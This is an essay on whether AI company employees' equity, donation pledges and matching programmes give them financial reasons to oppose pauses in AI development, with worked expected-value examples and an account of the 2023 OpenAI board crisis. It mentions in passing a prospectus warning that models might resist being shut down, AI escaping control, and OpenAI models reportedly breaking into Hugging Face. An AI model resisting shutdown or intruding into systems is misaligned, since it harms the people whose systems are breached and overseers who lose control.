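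Companies also choose when to pause, and they are more likely to do it when it costs them little. A leading company whose sales are doubling can afford to wait, but a company that has just missed its revenue target may judge the same test result differently. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) wants investors to examine that second case. Anthropic paused while it was growing quickly and had more than $100 billion in hand, so its pauses are poor evidence of what a company would do, or what its staff would tolerate, if a pause threatened its survival.

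Investors treated all the pauses of 2026 as interruptions that would end soon. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" to make AI safe (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), which is nine to 17 times as long as the winter delay. A pause that long, or one without an end date, would force investors to ask whether the growth they had paid for would come at all. About three-quarters of Anthropic's offer price rested on that growth.

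## Whether AI company equity pays off if AI goes badly

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so it pays off only if the company survives, courts still enforce the claim, money still buys things worth having, and the holder is alive to spend it. A pause would reduce the value of an employee's stake, but some outcomes without a pause would reduce it much more.

### One stake in five futures

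Suppose an employee holds $10 million of vested equity that doubles if AI development continues and goes well, and that a serious pause reduces that $20 million by 30 percent.

| Future | The stake | The holder |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling succeeds and people prosper | $20 million | Alive and rich |
| A pause comes first and people prosper later | $14 million | Alive and a little less rich |
| AI kills people or takes power from them | Nothing, or a claim that nobody enforces | Dead or powerless |
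| The state takes control of the companies | Anything from nothing to the market price | Alive, and dependent on the terms |
| Wealth is so plentiful or so widely shared that shares matter little | Possibly a large sum that buys little extra | Alive, and about as well off as everyone else |

The third row slightly understates what employees could earn. A company whose AI eventually escapes control could be very profitable before then, and its staff could sell their shares during that time. Someone who expects a disaster in ten years can sell this year and enjoy the proceeds for most of a decade.

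If the government takes control of an AI company, what shareholders get depends on how it does so. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but a government can control a company without taking its shares. In September 2008 the US government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders kept their shares, but the Treasury got the right to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock for almost nothing, and from 2012 it collected nearly all the profits.

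OpenAI's operating agreement once advised investors to think of their money as a donation and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also put the warning on its website, and heise online's *Investments are donations* interpreted this uncertainty as the reason for the comparison with a donation. The warning did not deter investors. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* mentioned it alongside a funding round, led by SoftBank, that valued the company at $300 billion.

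Money could lose its importance because everyone has plenty, or because governments tax and share out the gains. A mild form of sharing has already begun. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei counts a recent contribution of 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund among the company's costly decisions. If Anthropic issued new shares for the gift, the dilution cost the holder of a $10 million stake about $500,000.

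The economist Caleb Maresca models the opposite possibility in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In his model, AI takes over human work, and each household's share of the new AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Owning equity beforehand would matter more, because wages could no longer make up for not having it. An employee who believes this has a stronger financial reason to keep her equity, and to resent a pause that reduces its value, than one who expects general abundance.

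### Why the stake leaves out most of the harm

A stake can grow many times over if AI goes well, but it can't fall below zero. Shareholders have limited liability, so they don't owe damages beyond what their company is worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion. Other people bear the rest.

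The gap is much larger for human extinction. Even at $100,000 a life, far below the value any rich country uses in its safety rules, the lives of 8.2 billion people come to $820 trillion, more than 500 times Anthropic's value at its offer price. A holder who cared only about her shares would treat a 10 percent risk of extinction the same as a 10 percent risk of bankruptcy.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how harm to others can also hurt shareholders. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word such a risk for investors. The filing warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported, and that models might resist being shut down. Securities law requires companies to describe threats to the investment, so the filing mostly describes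 how these dangers could affect the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". thezvi complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the company sound as normal as possible.

Equity therefore gives its holders a reason to prevent disasters that people survive. An AI-assisted attack that killed a thousand people would bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, and the share price would fall. But shareholders' losses stop growing once the damage is large enough to wipe out the company, and the worst risks involve more damage than that.

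### Does losing everything make a holder cautious?

Defenders of equity pay can reply that an equity holder loses everything in a catastrophe, including her life, and so has every reason to be careful. But the risk to her shares and the risk to her life need to be calculated separately, because they lead to different conclusions about her incentives.

Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, wrote in September that he saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, according to Hindustan Times. If the chance of survival is 90 percent without a pause and 98 percent with a serious one, the employee's $10 million stake has an expected payout of 0.9 × $20 million, or $18 million, without the pause, and 0.98 × $14 million, or $13.7 million, with it. The pause lowers the expected payout from her shares, although it removes four-fifths of the risk that everyone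 dies.

In general, a pause that costs a fraction f of the stake's value, and raises the chance of survival from p to q, increases the expected payout only if

q × (1 − f) > p

With p at 90 percent, a six-week halt that costs 1.3 percent pays for itself if it raises the chance of survival to 91.2 percent. A four-month release delay that costs 4 percent has to raise it to 93.8 percent. A coordinated slowdown that postpones earnings by a year costs nearly 11 percent and can't pay for itself even if it eliminates the risk. The reply is therefore right about short pauses that substantially reduce the risk, but it fails for long ones unless the holder thinks catastrophe is much more likely than 10 percent.

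Counting the risk to her own life may change the answer. US agencies put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide, for instance, whether a road barrier is worth building. They infer it from choices such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each want $1,350 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they want $13.5 million for one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation set it at $13.2 million for 2023 and has raised it a little since, so $13.5 million is a reasonable round figure. At that value, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth $135,000 to an average American.

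The pause costs the employee $6 million if she survives. Since she has a 90 percent chance of surviving without the pause, its expected cost is $5.4 million. This excludes the shares she would lose in a catastrophe, because she would not be alive to use them. The pause also raises her chance of survival by eight percentage points, which is worth $1.08 million at the official figure, so she still comes out well behind.

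But the official figure of $13.5 million is for an average American, and people pay more for safety as they get richer. That figure is roughly five times what an average American earns over a working life. If the employee also values her life at five times her wealth, and expects to have $20 million, each percentage point of survival probability is worth $1 million to her. The eight points are then worth $8 million, more than the pause costs, so a purely selfish employee should want the pause.

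Under this rule, the threshold for accepting a 30 percent loss is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points in the chance of survival, whether the stake is $10 million or $21 billion. But another billion adds little to an already comfortable life, so rich people may value their lives at more than five times their wealth. If they do, the threshold is lower for founders than for engineers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs extinction risk against faster growth for humanity as a whole, found its results "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion, which in its model also determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. It concluded that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under assumptions that place a high value on growth.

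The reply's greater weakness is its assumption that a pause would reduce the risk by eight points. A company that pauses alone might reduce it by one point or less, since its rivals would continue, and the person deciding may think that stopping would make things worse. If the pause reduced the risk by one point, the employee would have to value her life at 40 times the official figure to accept it for her own sake. Self-interest can therefore support a coordinated pause that greatly reduces the risk, but it gives little support to a unilateral one.

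In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, though he included severe misuse and destabilised societies as well as threats to human existence. If AI had a 25 percent chance of killing her, a selfish person would value each percentage point of survival probability about a third more than the usual calculation suggests, because she would be less likely to live to spend the money she kept.

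### What Drake Thomas offered to give up

Burning all his equity would cost Drake Thomas far more than a pause would, but he has offered to do it for a "1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive". That means one percentage point, or slightly less if he meant a relative increase.

At the official figure, a selfish person would pay up to $135,000 for that point, so someone with a smaller stake could make Thomas's offer out of pure self-interest. Thomas has not said how much he holds, but Hill estimates that 96 percent of Anthropic's staff have more than $1 million. For someone with a $10 million stake, $135,000 is 1.35 percent of it. If they valued their life at five times their wealth, the point would be worth 5 percent of the stake. If they also had a partner and two children, and valued each of those lives as highly as their own, it would be worth 20 percent.

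Concern for strangers easily accounts for the rest. Raising 8.2 billion people's chance of survival by one percentage point saves an average of 82 million lives. Someone who gives up $10 million for that pays about 12 cents a life. Almost anyone who cares about strangers at all should accept the trade, and Thomas's "we" suggests that he was thinking of them. For someone with a large stake, his statement makes sense mainly as concern for others.

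But nobody has offered Thomas this trade, and it is easier to say in a post that he would accept it than to do so. An employee who made the trade would definitely lose money in exchange for a change in risk that she could not observe.

### Whether markets price the danger

If investors took catastrophic risk into account, the price of a stake would reflect it, and staff could learn something about the danger from the market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for such a signal in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years. They posted their work on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, and it later became an academic paper.

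People save less when they expect to be dead, and also when they expect to be far richer, since in either case a dollar is worth more to them now than later. Lenders then demand a higher rate. As Chow and colleagues explain, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as industrialisation did, should therefore raise real rates whether it turns out well or badly. The standard formula is roughly

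r = ρ + δ + θ × g

where r is the real rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With impatience at 1 percent, growth at 2 percent, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. Long-term rates in 2023 were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away, or markets were badly wrong.

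Under the formula, an expected boom is much easier to detect than an expected disaster. Growth of 11 percent a year would raise the rate in this example from 3 to 12 percent. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, and would raise the rate only to about 4 percent. Long-term real rates in the United States rose by more than two points between the end of 2021 and late 2023, mostly because of inflation and the central bank's response to it. A movement that large could easily hide a one-point rise caused by fear of extinction. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they thought AI was safe.

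Several replies dispute even the first conclusion. An investor who is sure that the world will end soon can't get rich by betting on it, because the bet ties up her money until she is dead. She does better to spend the money, and a few worried people spending more will not move world interest rates. The bet can pay, though, if other investors come to share her view in time for her to profit. A LessWrong commenter on an appendix by Chow and colleagues thought that investors have no reason to research the risk at all. Analysts earn money by working out which of two shares is cheaper, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of doom is 1 or 10 percent.

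Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on saving depends on what AI produces. People would have less reason to save if AI only gave them more of what they already buy, but they would save for new and better things, such as a treatment for ageing, because a dollar could then buy more happiness later than it does now.

Maresca's 2025 model predicted higher interest rates, as households competed to build up wealth before the technology arrived. His later work predicts the opposite. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises the newer model, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. Because changing how AI's gains and losses fall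 on different people can reverse the prediction, an outsider can infer little about the danger from the level of interest rates.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates because AI could raise both a company's future profits and interest rates, and higher rates reduce what those profits are worth today. Fear of extinction also gives an investor no reason to sell Anthropic shares and buy government bonds, since extinction would destroy all assets at once.

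An outsider can't tell from Anthropic's first day of trading whether the share price included a discount for extinction risk. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), weeks after investors had read 93 pages of risks. Buyers may have thought the danger was small, or they may have seen no way to profit from it. Analysts also disagreed widely about the shares' value. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Morningstar valued them at $92, while Melius Research expected them to reach $155 within two years. Even after allowing for a 12 percent yearly return, the Melius figure is a third higher than Morningstar's, so a 10 percent discount for extinction risk would be too small to detect.

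*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into topics, matched these to the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers, and tested whether shares that moved with each kind of news earned different returns. Results varied by category. News about information, governance and regulation carried a positive price, meaning that investors earned more on shares that did well when there was more of this news. The paper interprets heavy coverage of these subjects as a sign of clearer policy. So investors seem to care about how governments will treat AI, which matters to shareholders whether or not AI endangers anyone. Past returns cannot show how the market prices human extinction, because it has never happened.

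*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests that AI shares may cost more because people fear AI will take their livelihoods. In its model, AI shares do well in the futures where that happens, so buyers pay extra for them as insurance. Extinction risk reduces this premium, because the futures in which AI is powerful enough to pay off hugely are also the most dangerous. In the model, households that cannot buy enough of this insurance may rationally want to block AI even when the good outcome is more likely than the bad one, and the paper suggests that some calls for a halt may come from this motive.

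AI company staff receive equity as part of their pay, which insures them against losing their jobs to AI. If AI replaced most workers but left people alive, an Anthropic engineer might lose her job and still be rich, while a neighbour in an ordinary office would lose her income with nothing to replace it. Both run the same risk of dying from AI, but the neighbour has an additional reason to want a pause.

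## Charitable pledges of equity

An employee who gives away some of her equity has less of her own money to lose in a pause. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, and the company adds shares to what they give. A pledge can therefore increase the total amount of money that depends on the share price, though much of it will go to charity. So whether the pledge makes a pause easier for her to accept depends on how much she cares about the charities.

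### From pledge to grant

A pledge is a promise, and the employee makes the gift later by transferring vested shares. One Anthropic employee has described his pledge of half his equity as legally binding.

The shares often go first to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor can never take the shares back, but she can claim a tax deduction in the year she gives them. She advises the charity on when to sell the shares and which nonprofits should get the money. The charity makes the final decision but nearly always follows her advice. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so it can stay in the account for years.

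Employees can give more by donating shares than by selling them and donating the cash. Suppose an employee bought 10,000 shares at their fair market value of $1.30, and they are now worth $83 each. If she sells them, she owes about 37 percent of the $817,000 gain at the top federal and California rates, or $303,000, and has $527,000 left to give. If she donates the shares, nobody pays tax on the gain and the charity gets $830,000, or 58 percent more. AllMind, a news aggregator, puts the benefit at up to 40 percent, which is more accurate for states with lower taxes. She can also deduct the value of the shares from her taxable income, up to 30 percent of that income each year.

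Newer staff save less tax by donating equity because they owe wage tax on a restricted stock unit as soon as it becomes a share. A share donated that day has no untaxed gain, so the donor gets only the deduction. Early employees with low exercise prices save the most, provided they exercise their options before the share price rises. One Anthropic employee believes that many colleagues used the cash from earlier tender offers to exercise more options so that they could give more later.

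Many Anthropic staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 because of the lock-up, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report republished by KSL. Some gave while the company was still private.

Charities may not support election candidates and may spend only a limited part of their money on lobbying. Pledged equity can therefore pay for safety research but not for the campaign of a senator who wants a pause. Drake Thomas, the safety employee who said he would burn his equity for a better chance of survival, found it easy to pledge half of it to charity. He has since wondered whether that was a mistake, because political giving might do more good even without the tax savings and the company's match.

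### Anthropic's donation match

By one employee's account, Anthropic matches share donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to 50 percent of their equity, and those from later staff one to one, on up to 25 percent. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that documents Anthropic filed with its prospectus confirm the two ratios. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, the one-to-one match applies to anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024.

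The evidence for the percentage limits is weaker. A forum user quoted a 2022 Anthropic job advertisement that gave the 50 percent limit. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers* gives both limits, but it may only be repeating accounts like these. Because most of Anthropic's staff joined after 2024, fewer than one in five can have the better terms.

Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, which have the same rights as ordinary shares except the right to vote. They generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. After staff gave shares in August 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for the match and paid it in October with about 28 million Class N shares. Those shares were worth $2.3 billion at the November offer price, so the charities gained.

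Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before the end of September. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that, at roughly $95 a share, staff have pledged about $23 billion and the match would add $53 billion, an average of 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged. If the estimate is right, the minority of staff on three-for-one terms pledged about two-thirds of the shares.

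Before the listing, Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders pay for the match. Issuing 550 million new shares would dilute everyone else, including employees who pledge nothing, by about 3 percent, or roughly $300,000 on a $10 million stake.

The match also makes it more expensive to resign, because staff can give only vested shares. Suppose an employee on the better terms has $4 million of unvested equity and has pledged half of it. If she leaves, she loses the $2 million she would have kept, and her charities lose $8 million, including the match. If she values a dollar to her charities as much as a dollar to herself, resigning in protest costs her the equivalent of $10 million, compared with $4 million without the match.

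### The co-founders' pledge

Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that all seven Anthropic co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Forbes then estimated each co-founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion. At the offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. Fore reports that Amodei said he made the pledge because he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

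Anthropic describes its co-founders' pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not settled when, how much or to whom they will give. A pledge of $112 billion implies an average stake of about $20 billion, so a co-founder with that stake who fulfills the pledge will give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. If a pause lowered the share price by 30 percent, the stake would lose $6 billion on paper, of which $1.2 billion would be the co-founder's own money. The co-founder could make up for that personal loss by giving less, but employees cannot take back shares they have already put in a donor-advised fund.

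### OpenAI's rules on giving equity

For years OpenAI did not let its staff give equity to charity. AllMind reports that the company kept the ban after a funding round in March 2025, saying its unusual structure required tight control over who owned its equity. Employees who wanted to give had to sell in a tender offer, pay the tax and donate what was left. They could not avoid a conflict of interest by giving their units away.

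In November 2025, OpenAI emailed current and former staff to say that those with eligible shares could now donate them to charity (Field, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, 2025). OpenAI had first told staff to expect a donation round about 18 months earlier, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). Only vested equity qualified. Staff had little time to decide how much to give, although OpenAI advised them to consult a tax or financial adviser first (Storyboard18, *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay*, 2025). As with tender offers, OpenAI's staff can donate equity only when the company allows it.

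### What a pledge does to the money at stake

Suppose an Anthropic employee with $10 million of vested shares pledges half of them on the three-for-one terms. She keeps $5 million, and charities get $20 million, of which $5 million comes from her and $15 million from the company. The amount that depends on the share price rises from $10 million to $25 million. This assumes that Anthropic pays the match in shares, as it did in October, and that the charities have not yet sold their shares.

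In general, if she pledges a fraction s of a stake worth V, and the company gives m shares for each of hers, the total that depends on the share price is

V × (1 + m × s)

The table compares her position with those of two colleagues, one who pledges a quarter on the one-for-one terms and one who pledges nothing. It assumes the same 30 percent fall as the earlier examples and ignores tax.

| | No pledge | A quarter, one for one | Half, three for one |
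|---|---|---|---|
| Employee keeps | $10 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| Charities get | $0 | $5 million | $20 million |
| Total that depends on the share price | $10 million | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Employee's loss in a 30 percent fall | $3 million | $2.25 million | $1.5 million |
| Charities' loss in a 30 percent fall | $0 | $1.5 million | $6 million |

The argument that pledging weakens the conflict of interest is that the pledge halves what the first employee would lose herself. The money in the donor-advised fund can no longer pay for her house or her children's education, so she has no selfish reason to care what happens to it.

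That argument is weaker if people care about proportional rather than dollar changes in their wealth, as economists often assume. If the employee has $2 million in other savings, a 30 percent fall in the share price cuts her wealth from $12 million to $9 million without the pledge, a loss of 25 percent. With the pledge, her wealth falls from $7 million to $5.5 million, a loss of 21 percent, which she may mind nearly as much.

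An altruistic employee may care more about the share price after pledging. A tenth million dollars adds little to one person's life, but a charity can often use its tenth million almost as well as its first. If GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, gave each household $1,000, then $20 million in pledged shares would reach 20,000 households. A 30 percent fall in the share price would leave out 6,000 of them, who would need the money as much as the rest. An employee who already has enough for herself could easily mind that more than losing $1.5 million of her own.

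A pledge weakens the stake of employees who mainly want the money for themselves, but may strengthen the stake of those who mainly want to give it away. The second group is probably more common among safety-minded staff than among the rest of the company.

### Thomas's argument about other donors

Thomas accepts that money pledged to charity is a source of bias, but he thinks his own shares add very little to it. His colleagues hold far more equity than he does, and many of them want to support the same causes. If Anthropic does well, those causes will get money whether or not he owns any shares. He estimates that without his pledge he would still have 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

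Someone whose pledge will send $20 million to charity provides about 1 percent of the money going to causes she supports if other donors are giving those causes about $2 billion. That is less than 3 percent of the $76 billion that TechCrunch expects from staff pledges and the match together. An altruist who shares her aims with even a small group of colleagues could therefore be in roughly the position that Thomas describes.

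If Thomas is right, an altruistic employee who refused all equity would still have almost the same charitable reason to want a high share price. So would a researcher at a nonprofit who has never worked at Anthropic but hopes its staff will fund her field. But refusing equity would remove the employee's personal stake, and it might weaken the charitable reason more than Thomas thinks, because people tend to care more about gifts they choose themselves than about equal gifts from someone else.

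If a pause cut the value of the $76 billion pool by 30 percent, the pool would lose about $23 billion. At $5,000 for each life saved, a common rough figure for the best health charities, that money would save about 4.6 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.06 percentage points would save slightly more on average. An altruist who believed that a pause would lower the risk by even 0.1 percentage points should therefore accept the loss.

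She could still reach the opposite conclusion if she expected the money to reduce the risk, for instance by paying for safety research. If she thinks $23 billion of research would lower the risk by two points and a pause by only one, the pledges give her a reason to oppose the pause, even if she ignores her own wealth. But nobody can measure either number, and she would have an obvious motive to prefer the estimate that would justify letting both her company and her charities grow.

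### Selling or keeping the pledged shares

Once shares are in a donor-advised fund and the lock-up has ended, the fund can sell them and buy other investments, often on the donor's advice. The sale would be tax-free. The value of that money would also no longer depend on whether development is paused, so the decision to sell matters for the donor's conflict of interest as well as for the charities.

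The usual reason to sell is risk. One investor's rough estimate, made while Anthropic was private, put its shares at three to five times the risk of a broad index fund. Donors who care about AI safety have a further reason, because so much of the money they collectively expect to give is already in Anthropic. If its shares soar, those donors will all be rich at once and good projects may run short, so an extra dollar will do less good. A donor who holds other assets will still have money to give if the shares collapse, when funding is scarce and an extra dollar does more.

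The case for keeping AI investments is that they would be worth the most when the money is most needed. Suppose that powerful AI is equally likely to arrive soon or late. AI shares would turn $10 million into $18 million if it comes soon and $6 million if it comes late, while an index fund would grow to $12 million either way, so both average $12 million. But if a dollar of safety work does three times as much good when AI comes soon, the AI shares do as much good on average as $30 million spent in the late case, compared with $24 million for the index fund.

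The two arguments differ on how much an extra dollar will achieve if AI comes soon. If so many donors are rich by then that a dollar does only half as much good as in the late case, the same calculation gives $7.5 million for the AI shares and $9 million for the index fund. Donors would have to judge whether the need for safety work will grow faster than the money available for it.

Someone who wants to bet on AI can do so without keeping Anthropic shares. Some donors prefer shares in chip makers and other AI companies, sometimes bought with borrowed money. An employee who made that swap would have less financial reason to oppose a pause by Anthropic alone, since she would lose little and might gain if its rivals took its customers. She would keep most of her reason to oppose a coordinated pause, because she would still lose money if the whole industry slowed down. To weaken that reason too,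 she would have to sell all her AI investments.

Selling shares can hurt other shareholders. One person estimated that selling a tenth of Anthropic's shares over six months would lower the price by about 8 percent, but called the estimate unstable. Investors might also lose confidence if the co-founders sold most of their stakes, even to give the money away.

Waiting to donate is also risky for donors who expect powerful AI within a few years. Safety organisations need time to hire people and finish their research, and shares still held in a donor-advised fund when the danger arrives will not have helped to reduce it. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and does not happen automatically once the money is available.

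### Safety organisations that depend on the share price

TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Some of these groups test the companies' models or argue publicly about whether development should slow down. If their income comes from Anthropic's shares, a pause could reduce that income.

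Suppose a safety group spends $20 million a year and gets 40 percent of it from Anthropic's staff. If the staff give a fixed number of shares each year, a 30 percent fall in the share price costs the group $2.4 million, enough to employ 12 people at $200,000 each. Its director might still call for a pause, but she would know whose jobs were at risk and that the donors could send their next grants elsewhere if they disliked her conclusions.

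This dependence can exist without personal profit. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not gain from it, according to the Associated Press. They also back Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. The nonprofit that holds their stake will still have more to give if Anthropic's shares rise.

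Charities that hold shares may have no say in how the company behaves. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Class N shares carry no vote and that Amodei votes the shares of two charities himself. Such a charity can lose money in a pause without having a vote on it.

Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, to which it gave 5 percent of its shares, is tied even more closely to growth. The company's board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises 50 percent above a baseline (The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first addition would come at $124.50 a share. The price rise and the added shares would together increase the fund's stake from about $70 billion to about $148 billion. A pause that kept the price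 below $124.50 would deprive the fund's future recipients of both. The co-founders' pledges, the staff programme and the fund together cover roughly 20 percent of the company.

These gifts could also help the case for a pause. Staff who worry that their employer is moving too fast can fund outside groups that say so, and a group with a secure budget can criticise more freely than an employee can. Anthropic itself gave $40 million of company money in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The Public Benefit Fund may not use its equity for lobbying or political gifts. Most staff cannot yet give away the bulk of their shares, so it is too early to know whether the recipients will become more cautious about criticising Anthropic.

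Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruist groups have learned not to rely on a single donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main funders, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Relying on several Anthropic employees would protect a group less than relying on unrelated donors, because all the employees' gifts would shrink together if the share price fell. A safety group would be freer to call for a pause if a donor sold her shares and gave it several years' budget in cash than if she promised it the same number of shares every year.

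## What AI company staff have done with equity at stake

Since 2023, staff at AI companies have threatened to resign together, signed a joint letter about slowing down, organised across companies and quit publicly. Nearly all of them held equity whose value their actions could change. Their financial interest usually matched another motive, such as loyalty or fear, so it is hard to tell how much the equity influenced them.

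### The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The three independent directors behind the decision held no equity in the company. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless those three resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within five days.

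The signatories gave a non-financial reason, writing that the directors "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees" (Vance, Ludlow and Savov, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*).

But many of them had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital had offered to buy staff equity at a valuation of $86 billion, in a tender offer due to close at the start of December. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The Information reported that investors had valued OpenAI at $27 billion in the previous sale, around April. An employee whose units were worth $1 million in April could expect about $3.2 million for them, before dilution, if the new sale went through, and perhaps nothing if the company fell apart. Some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to push the board into resigning, according to South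 China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

The December payout cannot explain most of the signatures. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so at least half of the 770 employees had joined that year, and new staff could not sell any units for two years. Only 23 people did not sign, so the newcomers must have signed at nearly the same rate as longer-serving staff. Money may still have influenced the newcomers, because they owned units that a collapse would have made worthless.

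People involved in OpenAI's November 2023 crisis describe several motives for employees' support of Sam Altman after the board fired him. Business Insider reported that December that colleagues had pressed some employees to sign the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and that few of them wanted to work there. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction. She thought some backed him for the money from the tender offer and others because they loved their team or their work. She also said many were afraid to oppose him. Toner was defending her own decision, but blaming money alone would have been an easier way to do that.

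Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and later signed the letter against the board. He wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, in a post that PYMNTS quoted. In October 2025 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had come to think OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. A collapse would have ended the research, the jobs and the value of the units together, so someone could fear it without deciding which loss mattered most.

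The threat to leave also carried little financial risk. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said publicly that the company would match their pay. Salesforce, a business software company, offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to another Fortune (2023) report.

Safety researchers may have signed less often than their colleagues. In *~700 out of ~770 OpenAI employees have signed the letter*, a forum user checked the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on using AI to explain the inner workings of AI models, and reported that only five of the nine still at the company had signed. If each of the nine had a 90 percent chance of signing, five or fewer would sign less than once in a hundred times. But the nine knew one another and may have decided together, and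 some of the other four may have signed later, as the total rose to 747. The user had also picked this paper out of many. If the gap is real, the form of pay cannot explain it, because the nine were paid in the same units as everyone else.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it soon named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. Two months earlier, Shear had written that if AI development was moving at a speed of ten, it should slow to one or two. Staff had other reasons to reject him, since they didn't know him and the board had barely explained Altman's dismissal. Shear himself wrote that the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Although the dispute was not about a pause, directors without equity had put the value of employees' equity at risk, and the employees reversed the decision by threatening to leave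 together. A board that ordered a long unilateral pause could face the same threat, and its rivals would have the same reason to offer employees jobs.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that evening, when akrolsmir (2026) copied the list, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort.

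The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. They did not ask any company to slow down, and none of them promised to stop work or back a unilateral pause. According to the statement, companies don't stop alone because each is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

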